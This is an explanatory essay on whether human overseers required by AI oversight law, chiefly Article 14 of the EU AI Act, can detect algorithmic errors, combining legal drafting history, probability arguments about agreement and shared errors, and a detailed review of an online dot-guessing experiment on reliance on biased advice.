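# Can human overseers tell when an algorithm is wrong? The assumption in AI oversight law and the evidence on it

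## What the law expects a human overseer to notice

Human oversight means that a person sees an algorithm's output and can accept, change or reject it before anyone acts on it. Many governments allow algorithms to be used in decisions about people's lives on that condition. The best-known such rule is Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), whose oversight duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers in North America have written similar rules. How much these rules protect people depends largely on whether the overseer can tell when the algorithm is wrong.

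Suppose a neighbour phones a child-protection agency, worried about a family. A caseworker opens the file, sees a risk score from a predictive model, and has to decide whether to send an investigator. Child-services workers already use models like this to help choose which families to investigate (Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

The caseworker is the *overseer*, the person who sees an algorithm's output and may accept, change or reject it. The score counts as *advice* because a human makes the final decision. If the score points towards an investigation and she closes the file, her decision is an *override*. A score that is wrong about this family alone, say because a clerk attached another child's records to the file, is a *single error*. Advice contains a *systematic error* if it is wrong in the same direction across many cases,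 or for one group of people. For example, the model may score poor families too high because public agencies hold more records on them. The caseworker may not be able to detect such an error from one file.

The caseworker can also make mistakes, either by following wrong advice (*over-reliance*) or by rejecting right advice (*under-reliance*). *Automation bias*, a term used in the AI Act, is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, without enough checking. She may also get little *outcome feedback*, which means learning the right answer after a decision. If she closes the file and nobody calls again, she still doesn't know whether the child was safe.

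### Three versions of Article 14

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems. Roughly, a system is high-risk if it serves a purpose on the list in the Act's Annex III, which includes biometric identification and the administration of justice, or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a toy. The duties fall on two bodies, which Article 3 defines; the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions in a marked-up copy of the Act. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* uses it. In the example, a software company would be the provider and the agency the deployer. (The drafts called the deployer the "user".)

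The core of the article hardly changed during the negotiations. Providers must build a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The negotiators did rewrite paragraph 4, which lists what an overseer must be able to do.

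The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) was the most demanding version. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission called human oversight "strictly necessary" to mitigate the risks of AI, along with data quality, documentation, transparency, accuracy and robustness. Its draft of paragraph 4 required measures that would enable overseers to "fully understand" what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it closely enough to detect signs of anomalies and deal with them as soon as possible. Full understanding was a lot to ask of a caseworker, since the developers of a machine-learning model often cannot explain a particular output themselves.

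Drafters in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to make clear that the technical requirements fall on the provider and to keep those requirements from becoming excessive. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the basis of the position ministers adopted that December, dropped the word "fully" and the passage on anomalies, so that overseers had only to understand the system and monitor it.

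The final wording, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives as it stood on 27 July 2026, lies between the two.

| What the overseer is to be able to do | European Commission, 2021 | Council of the EU, 2022 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | "fully understand" its capacities and limitations | "understand" them | "properly understand" the "relevant" ones |
| Detect anomalies | monitor the system so that signs of anomalies come to light and someone deals with them quickly | monitor the system; no mention of anomalies | monitor it, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies" |
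| Resist automation bias | "remain aware" of the tendency | "remain aware" of it | "remain aware" of it |
| Override | disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation | the same | the same |
| Limit on the whole list | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |

The change in the anomaly clause bears on what an overseer has to notice. The 2021 wording required monitoring to be good enough for anomalies to be detected. Under the adopted wording, detection is a purpose of the monitoring, so a provider could argue that it has complied if its system gives the overseer a fair chance of detecting anomalies.

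The clause on automation bias appears in all three versions and requires little. A caseworker who has seen a training slide on over-reliance counts as "aware" of it. Point (b) does not require anyone to check whether that awareness changes what she does with the next score. There is also no matching clause on under-reliance, although a caseworker who dismisses correct warnings can do just as much harm.

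The power to override applies "in any particular situation", one case at a time, so it suits single errors well. Systematic errors fall more under the monitoring duty in point (a), or to the deployer, which must monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

All three versions also use the verb "enable". Article 14 is mostly an instruction to providers about how to build and hand over a system. It gives the caseworker an opportunity to catch errors but no duty to do so. The closest it comes to a duty to check is for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

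### Who may serve as an overseer

The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements cover much of what Article 14 leaves open. Without competence, the caseworker can't form a view of the family worth setting against the score. Authority lets her close a high-scoring file without first persuading a supervisor. Without support, which presumably means time and someone to ask, she can't use her competence or authority in practice.

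The Act does not define any of the four. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when implementing the provider's oversight measures. An agency that gives each caseworker three minutes per file might breach the duty to provide "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum time. Competence in a job also does not necessarily make someone competent at spotting a model's mistakes. A caseworker may have handled child-protection cases for twenty years without ever finding out which of the scores she saw were wrong.

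### The timetable after the 2026 Omnibus

None of this is binding yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk chapter was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards for compliance and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time. The European Parliament and Council of the EU therefore postponed the dates a few days before the deadline, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems classed as high-risk under product-safety law.

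If a system is on the market before the rules take effect for it, the Act applies only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A European public body that runs a high-risk scoring tool today could therefore keep using it for almost four more years before Article 14 applied to it.

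The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone. (A search of its text does turn up "Article 14(4)" several times, but the references are to an older regulation on market surveillance.) It did touch both articles from the outside:

- By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where the duties in Articles 9 to 15, and so the oversight duty too, may be limited for high-risk products because sectoral law already gives equivalent protection.
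- Machinery leaves the direct reach of Article 14. The Commission is to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules instead.
- The Commission's guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements must now cover Article 26 as well as Article 14, which may eventually give "competence" and "support" some content.

The AI literacy requirement in Article 4 did become weaker. In 2024 it obliged all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators gave the burden on smaller firms as a reason. Article 26(2) still sets a stricter requirement for high-risk systems, so the caseworker's employer would still have to train her.

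### Similar duties outside the EU

Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned disputed risk assessments in the United States, either those that courts use in criminal cases or the child-welfare agency's screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He identified the central principle of each document and found three across the set, which he ranked by strictness.

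The mildest rules restrict only decisions that a machine takes alone. The model for these is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which limits significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Stricter rules stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice. The strictest demand that the human contribution be "meaningful". In Washington State, for instance, public agencies may use facial recognition in certain settings only if high-impact decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". When Canadian federal agencies use high-risk systems, a human must intervene in the process and make the final decision.

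The survey shows that such duties are widespread, but it can't establish how widespread. Green found his documents through searches, news stories and the academic literature, some of the bills may never have become law, and a quarter of the collection deals with just two American cases. His more telling observation is that policymakers who call for oversight appeal to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects them. When they do cite research on how people work with algorithms, it is usually to express doubts, above all about over-reliance. Green counts the Commission's 2021 proposal among the documents that do this. The drafters of the AI Act therefore knew of a weakness in the safeguard they were prescribing, and they responded by asking that overseers be aware of it.

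### The premise

Green concludes that these policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption", namely that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he would shift the main burden from individual overseers to institutions. The economists Biermann, Horton and Walter, who put the assumption to a direct experimental test, framed it more narrowly. In their version, which is the *premise* examined here, overseers can detect errors in advice by comparing it with their own judgement. Spelled out for the caseworker, the premise is a chain:

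1. She forms her own judgement of how much danger the child is in.
2. She notices a gap between that judgement and the score.
3. She attributes the gap to a mistake by the algorithm, and not to one of her own.
4. She decides better as a result than if she had simply followed the score.

Critics infer this from the Act, which never states it. How fair the inference is depends on which parts of Article 14 one relies on. The article requires oversight to be "effective" and aims it especially at the risks that other safeguards have missed, which makes the overseer a last line of defence. A power to override is also of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it. On this reading, the legislators must have believed in something like the four steps.

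A defender of the Act can reply that the final text only requires providers to "enable" overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and does not guarantee that they will succeed. The defender can add that a caseworker can spot some faults without comparing their own judgement of a family with the algorithm's, such as when every family that week gets the same score or a child's file shows a date of birth in 1950. "Anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" may well refer mainly to faults like these.

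That reply works for visible faults. It works much less well for a score that looks plausible but is too high. The provider's instructions may warn about such cases, but otherwise the caseworker can only compare the score with her own reading of the file. Article 14 does not require her to form that reading before she sees the score.

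## What comparing two judgements can reveal in theory

Suppose the caseworker reads the file and writes down "investigate" before she opens the score, which points towards closing the case. One of the two judgements is wrong. We can use probability to work out whether she can tell which, and under a few simplifying assumptions the answers are exact.

### A single disagreement

Treat the score as a yes-or-no recommendation. Let p be the share of cases in which the overseer's own judgement is right, and q the share in which the algorithm is right. Assume that their errors are *independent*, meaning that the overseer is no more likely to be wrong about a family when the algorithm is wrong about it too. The two agree if both are right, which has probability pq, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). So:

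agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A hypothetical caseworker who is right 70% of the time judges 1,000 files, first alongside an algorithm that is right 90% of the time and then alongside one that is right 60% of the time.

| Per 1,000 files | Algorithm 90% right | Algorithm 60% right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the algorithm | 100 | 400 |
| Disagreements | 340 | 460 |
| Disagreements where the algorithm is wrong | 70 | 280 |
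| Disagreements where the caseworker is wrong | 270 | 180 |
| Right decisions if she always follows the algorithm | 900 | 600 |
| Right decisions if she always follows herself | 700 | 700 |

If she treats every disagreement as a flag, she catches an algorithm's error whenever she is right herself and flags its correct advice whenever she is wrong. Her hit rate therefore equals her own accuracy, 70%, and her false-alarm rate is 30%, however good the algorithm is. But the better algorithm gives her far more correct advice to flag by mistake, so about 79% of her flags are false alarms, compared with about 39% with the weaker one.

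The right response to a disagreement therefore depends on whether she or the algorithm is more accurate. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding the algorithm whenever they disagree is the same as ignoring it, which is better than following it only if p is greater than q. With the better algorithm, she would make 200 fewer right decisions that way. She could instead look again whenever they disagree, but she would have to review 340 cases to find 70 errors. The third step of the premise, in which she attributes the difference to the algorithm, requires her to know which of them is more accurate, and she cannot learn that from one disagreement.

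### A record of agreement

With enough files, she could tell from her agreement rate which of the two algorithms she is overseeing. By the formula, she will agree with the better one on 66% of files and with the weaker one on 54%. She needs between 60 and 70 files for that 12-point gap to amount to two standard errors, the usual rough test for ruling out chance. This assumes she knows the algorithm is one of these two and only has to decide which. An agency that compared the observed agreement rates of two tools would need about 130 files for each.

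The number of files needed rises steeply for less accurate overseers. Each extra percentage point of accuracy in the algorithm moves the agreement rate by 2p − 1 points, where p is the overseer's own accuracy. That is 0.4 points for the caseworker. For a colleague who is right 60% of the time it is 0.2, and he needs more than 270 files. At p = 0.5 it is zero, because someone who guesses will agree half the time with any algorithm, however accurate it is.

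She also has to know her own accuracy. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) points out that people who treat the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy will underrate every adviser unless they are always right themselves. Even a perfect algorithm would agree with the caseworker only 70% of the time, so no algorithm could appear more accurate than she is. If she knows that her p is 0.7, she can correct for this, and an agreement rate of 66% then implies an algorithm that is right 90% of the time.

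But swapping p and q in the formula does not change the result. A caseworker who is right 70% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time will conclude from the same 66% agreement that the algorithm is right 70% of the time, when it is actually right 90% of the time. She cannot discover this mistake from her record of agreements.

Statisticians call this an *identification problem*: different states of the world produce the same data, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Epidemiologists face this problem when they have two imperfect tests for a disease and no reliable one to check them against. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain the standard approach, which is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent counts in the data. Two tests on one population give three independent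 counts, but there are five unknowns: how common the disease is, and for each test, how often it detects the disease and how often it correctly clears a healthy subject. A third test brings the totals to seven counts and seven unknowns, so all of them can be estimated. Adding a second population with a different rate of disease instead also works, because it gives six counts and six unknowns.

In an agency, the third test could be a colleague who reads the same files. Suppose he is right 80% of the time. The caseworker will then agree with the algorithm on 66% of files and with the colleague on 62%, and the colleague will agree with the algorithm on 74%. If all three do better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits those rates. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) gives general methods for such estimates. These methods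 still require independent errors, and someone has to collect the judgements and do the calculations. A caseworker who has only her own judgement and the algorithm's score is in the two-test situation.

Unless an overseer assumes that her errors are independent of the algorithm's, she can infer very little from comparing their judgements. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both be fully correct, but if they agree on everything, no possible pair of results is ruled out, and both may have been wrong every time. A long run without disagreements is therefore weaker evidence of a sound algorithm than it seems.

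### Numerical estimates

Some algorithms produce an amount. Imagine one that estimates how many hours of home care a week a disabled person needs, and an assessor who makes her own estimate before she sees it. Each estimate is made up of the true need, a *bias* (an average error that recurs in every case) and noise that varies from case to case. When she subtracts her estimate from the algorithm's, the true need cancels out:

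gap = (algorithm's bias − assessor's bias) + (algorithm's noise − assessor's noise)

Over many clients the noise averages out, and she is left with the difference between the two biases. She can measure that difference as precisely as she likes, but she can't tell from it how large each bias is.

Suppose the algorithm is 20% too low on average with a spread (standard deviation) of 10%, while she is right on average with a spread of 40%. For clients who need 40 hours, the algorithm's estimates average 32 hours with a spread of 4, and hers average 40 with a spread of 16. The gap between them averages 8 hours with a spread of about 16.5. A single gap of 8 hours is therefore uninformative, because she would often see gaps that large even if the algorithm were unbiased. Over 16 clients, the standard error of the average gap falls to about 4 hours, so an average gap of 8 hours is about two standard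 errors from zero.

It is encouraging that an overseer needs only sixteen clients to detect a systematic error. Single errors are harder to detect, because a one-off mistake would have to exceed about 33 hours, more than 80% of what the client needs, to be two standard deviations outside the usual differences between her judgement and the algorithm's.

If the assessor is the biased one instead, the algorithm's estimates centre on the correct 40 hours and hers on 48, which is 20% too high. The average gap is again 8 hours, whether she assesses 16 clients or 16,000. If she takes her own average as the standard, she will try to correct an algorithm that had nothing wrong with it.

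*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who make this mistake with political news. People in the model never learn the true facts. They judge a source by how closely its reports correlate with their own reasoning, which they assume is unbiased. If it is unbiased, they eventually learn how accurate each source is, however noisy their reasoning. If it is slightly biased, the harm depends on how noisy it is.

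In the model, suppose a person's reasoning has a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and 0.1 with a political leaning, and a source has a correlation of 0.6 with each. She knows that her reasoning is weak, so she expects even a perfect source to have a correlation of only 0.2 with it. The observed correlation is 0.18. A third of that comes from the shared leaning, but she takes all of it as evidence of accuracy, so she credits the source with a correlation of 0.9 with the truth instead of 0.6. The same equations would apply to a caseworker and an algorithm that both lean towards suspecting poor families.

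### Errors in common

It is generous to assume that the caseworker and the model err independently, because they largely draw on the same records. If a clerk has attached another child's history to the file, both may be wrong. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, a simulation study of medical tests, gives two general reasons for shared errors. Different tests often measure the same thing, and all of them may depend on how severe the condition is. In child protection, the second reason would correspond to families whose situation is hard for anyone to assess.

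In the earlier example, the caseworker is right 70% of the time and the algorithm 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, she is also wrong on 30 of the 100 files that the algorithm got wrong. If she is instead wrong on 60 of them, with both overall accuracies unchanged, her hit rate falls from 70% to 40%, while the agreement rate rises from 66% to 72%. Pescetelli and Yeung describe this result as a flaw in any method based on agreement, since people overrate advisers who share their mistakes. Even if only 40 errors are shared, the agreement rate is 68%, and a caseworker who assumes independence will estimate the algorithm's accuracy at 95%.

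Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure shared errors with a statistic called kappa. They subtract the agreement rate expected from independent errors from the observed rate, then divide by the largest possible excess, which is 1 minus the expected rate. A kappa of zero means independent errors. The correction matters because accurate judges agree often even when their errors are independent. In an example from *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of cases. The caseworker with 60 shared errors has a kappa of only about 0.18. At 0.41 she would share all 100 of the algorithm's errors and catch none. Even a kappa that sounds low can therefore mean that she misses most of the algorithm's errors.

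Most measured values come from picture recognition. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found kappas close to zero between people and the image classifiers of the time in two of their experiments, and noticeably more overlap between two people. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test of image models, reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports an average of 0.49 between pairs of people in a panel of ten. These results don't carry over directly to case files, but they suggest a person can be a more independent check on a machine than on another person.

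Using a second algorithm as the extra judge looks less promising. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the mistakes of the language models then available became more alike as the models became more capable.

An overseer can also create shared errors by looking at the score too early. If the caseworker adopts the score without thinking on half of her files, her hit rate drops from 70% to 35%, even if she reads the other half as carefully as before.

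### Sensitivity, threshold and rarity

So far the caseworker has objected whenever she disagreed with the algorithm. Real overseers can wait until they feel sure enough. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such decisions with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as noticing a faint stimulus. The theory separates two things that a count of caught errors combines. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell wrong advice from right. *Response bias* is her threshold for objecting, meaning how strong the evidence of an error must seem to her before she reports it.

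Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors too. The framework then needs a standard of fairness, because without one there is no fact about which outputs the overseer should have flagged. They also argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity and response bias.

In the usual mathematical version, the overseer's suspicion follows a bell curve across cases, wrong advice shifts the curve upwards, and she objects when her suspicion passes the threshold. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, measures her sensitivity. A hit rate of 70% with a false-alarm rate of 30% corresponds to a shift of about 1.05. The next table keeps that sensitivity fixed and changes only the threshold.

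| Threshold for objecting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of objections that are right, if 10% of advice is wrong | The same, if 1% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Middle | 70% | 30% | 21% | 2.3% |
| High | 28% | 5% | 38% | 5.3% |

With a higher threshold, her objections are more often right, but she misses most of the errors. In the last column, where only one piece of advice in a hundred is wrong, nearly all her objections are mistaken at any of these thresholds.

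The same problem affects much better detectors. Lewis and Torgerson consider an English farm with 118 cattle in an area where bovine tuberculosis is rare. After one animal tests positive, the others get a blood test that detects about 91% of infected animals and correctly clears 96.5% of healthy ones. If one of them tests positive, there is still about an 80% chance that it is healthy.

A rational overseer sets her threshold for objecting by how rare wrong advice is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* gives a case for a low threshold, since in pill dispensing a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a missed error could mean that a patient gets the wrong drug. If both mistakes are equally harmful and one piece of advice in ten is wrong, she should object only when her evidence is at least nine times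 as likely under wrong advice as under right advice. If one in a hundred is wrong, the evidence must be at least 99 times as likely. The caseworker's disagreement alone is about 2.3 times as likely under wrong advice as under right advice (70% against 30%).

So someone who almost never objects to a very accurate system may be reasoning correctly and still miss most of its errors. An observer would find it hard to distinguish her from someone with automation bias. A reminder to "remain aware" of that bias might lower her threshold for objecting, but it would not change her sensitivity, because it gives her no new information about the family.

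### When the premise holds

The conditions for detecting systematic errors are demanding, but an organisation could meet them. The overseer has to record her judgement before she sees the advice, do better than chance, and make mostly different mistakes from the algorithm's. She needs a series of comparable cases. If the algorithm is biased against a group that makes up a tenth of her clients, she needs 160 clients to get the 16 gaps in the home-care example, and she has to think of sorting them by group. She also needs an outside check on her own bias, such as outcome feedback or further independent judges.

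To detect a single error, the overseer has to be more reliable than the algorithm in that case. This seems unlikely wherever the algorithm is better on average. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note the irony that developers often build these systems to outdo the human experts who then oversee them. One of their four conditions for effective oversight is *epistemic access*: the person must know enough about the situation, though not necessarily perfectly, to recognise a risk and what would avert it. They also mention the hope that people may judge unusual cases better than machines do.

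The arithmetic supports that hope, because p and q are averages. Suppose that on 200 of her 1,000 files the caseworker knows something that is not in the model's data, perhaps because she has visited the home or heard that a violent partner has just moved back in. She is right on 98% of those files and 63% of the rest, which still makes 70% overall. The algorithm is right 90% of the time on both kinds of file. On the 200 files the two will disagree about 23 times, and she will be right in about 20 of those cases. If she overrides the algorithm only on those files, total errors fall from 100 to 84. She catches only a fifth of the algorithm's errors, but the decisions are better than either would have made alone.

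She has to know which files those are. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that a person's confidence can stand in for outcome feedback, since people tend to be right more often when they feel sure. An overseer who gives more weight to agreement on cases she is sure of can learn that an adviser is better than she is, which she could not learn from raw agreement rates. But her confidence has to track her accuracy. If the caseworker feels just as sure about another 200 files on which she is right only 63% of the time, and overrides the scores on those too, total errors rise to about 138, compared with the 100 she would have had by following every score.

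## The dot-guessing experiment, a direct test of the premise

In December 2021 three economists ran an online experiment that gave participants much of what an overseer would need to compare two judgements. Each person wrote down an answer, then saw an algorithm's advice and could change the answer. They did this sixteen times, and the algorithm always erred in the same direction. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) presented the results as evidence against the premise. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) returned to the same results, reported on one more group of participants and drew more cautious conclusions.

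### The task

Participants had 60 seconds to guess the number of blue dots in an image. Each image contained between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in that time. Participants then saw the same image with the algorithm's estimate and entered a second guess. A final screen showed both guesses. Everyone in the main experiment saw the same sixteen images and got the same advice.

The algorithm was a simple rule with no machine learning in it. It counted the dots in three small squares, each a twenty-fifth of the image, and multiplied the average by 25. That works well if the dots are spread evenly. The researchers crowded them towards the centre and let the algorithm sample only from the thin edges, so its estimates always came out too low. In the first round there were about 1,640 dots and the advice was about 600. (The 2022 paper gives these as rounded logarithms, 7.4 and 6.4.)

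The 1,263 people in the main experiment were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers assigned them at random to four conditions:

- **No information.** Participants saw the advice and nothing else. They never learned the true number.
- **Explanation.** Together with the advice they saw the three squares marked on the image and a text describing the rule. The text did not say that the advice was too low, but an attentive reader could work it out.
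- **Outcome feedback.** They learned the true number at the end of every round.
- **Explanation and feedback.** They got both.

Participants received 90 cents, plus up to 15 cents for each of their 32 guesses. The bonus shrank by a fiftieth of a cent for every dot of error, so a guess 750 or more dots off earned nothing. They earned $2.33 on average for about 14 minutes' work.

In one respect, the experiment is a generous test of the premise. The premise first assumes that overseers form their own judgement, and participants had to do so and were paid for it. Article 14 requires neither an independent judgement nor payment for one. The task also needs no expert knowledge. But few people have practice guessing whether an image holds 600 dots or 1,600, whereas a caseworker has at least seen many families.

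### Results in the four conditions

The researchers measured distances in natural logarithms:

distance to the advice = |log(advice) − log(second guess)|

distance to the truth = |log(truth) − log(second guess)|

A distance of 0.69 means that one number is twice the other. The logarithm limits the influence of the enormous numbers a few people typed in, so the researchers did not have to exclude anyone. They averaged each person's sixteen rounds and then compared the conditions. The figures in brackets below are the averages converted back into ratios.

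| Condition | People | Distance to the advice | Distance to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 324 | 0.426 (a factor of 1.5) | 0.897 (a factor of 2.5) |
| Explanation | 314 | 0.842 (2.3) | 1.258 (3.5) |
| Outcome feedback | 312 | 0.711 (2.0) | 0.479 (1.6) |
| Explanation and feedback | 313 | 0.969 (2.6) | 0.792 (2.2) |

People who got neither the explanation nor feedback stayed close to the advice, and their guesses were far from the truth. Those who got only the explanation stayed further from the advice, but their guesses were worse. Feedback alone also led people away from the advice and made their guesses much better. Those who got both ended up furthest from the advice, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group that got neither. All other differences from that group are significant at the 1% level.

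Biermann and colleagues ask readers to rely on the differences between conditions, because the absolute distances depend heavily on the task. The premise concerns someone who has only the advice and her own judgement, as participants did in the no-information condition, so the argument about that condition has to rest on what they did from round to round.

### The credence-good argument

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. A restaurant meal is an *experience good* because the diner can judge it after eating. With a *credence good*, the buyer can't judge the quality even afterwards. For example, someone who eats an apple sold as organic still doesn't know whether the farmer used pesticides.

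Biermann and colleagues argued in 2022 that policymakers, including the drafters of the AI Act, treat algorithmic advice as an experience good, which is the premise in economic terms. They claimed that advice is often a credence good instead, like the organic apple.

With older credence goods, such as medical treatment or car repair, the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer does not. According to *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024), experts in such markets may provide too little treatment or charge for unnecessary services. Biermann and colleagues take no position on whether the developers of an algorithm know how good it is. Their practical point, that a child-protection agency cannot count on its caseworkers to report that a scoring tool it bought is bad, holds either way.

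*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this, from an experiment in which participants could buy advice on forecasting stock prices. They offered the most for advice from an algorithm and relied on it as heavily as on advice from financial experts, although it was no better than the alternatives. Their overpaying shows that they expected too much of the algorithm, but it doesn't by itself show that they couldn't have learned better from longer use.

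Participants in the dot experiment showed no sign of learning over the rounds that the advice was too low. If they could assess the advice by using it, their second guesses should have gradually moved away from it. In the no-information condition, the average second guess was closer to the advice than the average first guess in all sixteen rounds, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one. The average distance between second guess and advice barely changed, from 0.37 in rounds 5 to 8 to 0.40 in rounds 13 to 16.

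### Was it a mistake to follow the advice?

Moving towards bad advice makes a guess worse only if the first guess was closer to the truth. In round one the average first guess was about 400 dots, further from the 1,640 on the screen than the algorithm's advice of 600. A participant who started at 400 and moved up to 500 got closer to the truth by following advice that was far too low. So did one who started at 5,000 and came down to 3,000.

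This was the usual situation. When participants had no information, the advice was closer to the truth than their first guesses were on average in 14 of the 16 rounds. When they had only the explanation, it was closer in 13. A participant could therefore have understood the algorithm's bias perfectly and still have been right to move towards the advice, at least in terms of accuracy. The bonus depended on how many dots an answer was off by, and anyone who copied the round-one advice exactly was about 1,000 dots short and earned nothing for it. That people moved towards the advice on average does not establish that they failed to notice anything wrong with it.

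The round-one numbers also show how a comparison can point the wrong way. To someone who had guessed 400, advice of 600 would have looked too high, if anything. One participant wrote afterwards, "I figured that it was overestimating". But the typical person's own judgement was off by more than the advice. (Very low entries pull an average of logarithms down sharply, so the median participant may have guessed more than 400.)

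Better evidence comes from people whose first guess lay between the advice and the truth, for example at 1,000 dots in round one. For them, any move towards the advice was away from the truth. Biermann and colleagues state that these participants also moved towards the advice in every round, and conclude that they did not recognise the bias. This observation counts most against the premise, but it is also the least documented. The published tables pool all participants, so readers can't check how many people were in this group or how far they moved.

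These people were not necessarily careless. If someone guesses 1,000, sees advice of 600 and believes that she and the algorithm are about equally good, it is reasonable for her to settle near 800. But she would not do that if she knew the advice was much too low, and according to the premise, she should have been able to tell by comparing it with her own guess.

A few participants noticed the error. One wrote in the closing comments, "I thought the algorithm consistently underestimated the number of dots". Others noticed nothing or got the direction of the error wrong. The researchers conclude that most participants followed the advice closely and never realised that they could do better. They inferred this from the guesses, because they did not ask participants during the task how accurate the algorithm seemed.

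That also makes the paper's formal result, that people "perceive" the advice as a credence good, an awkward description. A shopper who perceives the organic label as a credence good knows that she is taking it on trust, whereas the participant who "quickly began to depend on the algorithm" seems to have thought she had a good adviser. The data fit better with the claim that the advice *was* a credence good under these conditions, because most people who used it did not find out how good it was. It need not be one under other conditions, such as when the true number appears on the screen after every round and anyone can check the advice against it.

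### How the advice changed people's own judgement

Only participants' first guess in round one was free of the algorithm's influence. After that, they knew what sort of numbers it produced. The researchers' plots of the distribution of guesses clearly show *anchoring*, the pull of a number already seen on a later estimate.

In round one, the first guesses are so widely scattered that their distribution is nearly flat. After the advice appears, the second guesses cluster around it. In round two, the first guesses, made before the new advice appears, cluster around the advice from round one. The second guesses then cluster around the new advice. Biermann and colleagues report the same pattern for the remaining rounds.

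People who received feedback had another number to start from, which allows a further check using the round-by-round tables. The next table gives the average distance between guesses and the current advice in two of the conditions. From round 5 on, each row averages four rounds.

| Round | No information: first guess | No information: second guess | Feedback: first guess | Feedback: second guess |
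|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.59 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 1.71 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 5–8 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 9–12 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 13–16 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The distances partly depend on the image, so comparing within a row is safer than comparing down a column. In round one, the two groups' first guesses were about equally far from the advice. In rounds 9 to 12, when both groups looked at the same images, the first guesses of people without feedback were within 0.53 of an estimate they had not yet seen, while those of people with feedback were 0.78 away. People without feedback had probably got their idea of what 600 dots look like from the algorithm.

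Using the algorithm's last estimate as a starting point can be sensible for someone who has no other scale and thinks the algorithm is competent. But it ruins the comparison that the premise depends on, because by the later rounds earlier advice had already shaped participants' own judgements. Their errors had become more like the algorithm's, which made the algorithm look better. People who learn to imitate an algorithm can mistake their growing agreement with it for evidence that it is reliable. One participant reported with apparent satisfaction that, as the study went on, they "got close to guessing what the algorithm predicted".

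Anchoring also complicates the finding that the advice beat people's first guesses in 14 of 16 rounds, because earlier advice may have kept those guesses low. Biermann and colleagues accept that only round one offers a clean comparison. In that round, the algorithm did somewhat better than the average participant, but a sizeable share of people beat it.

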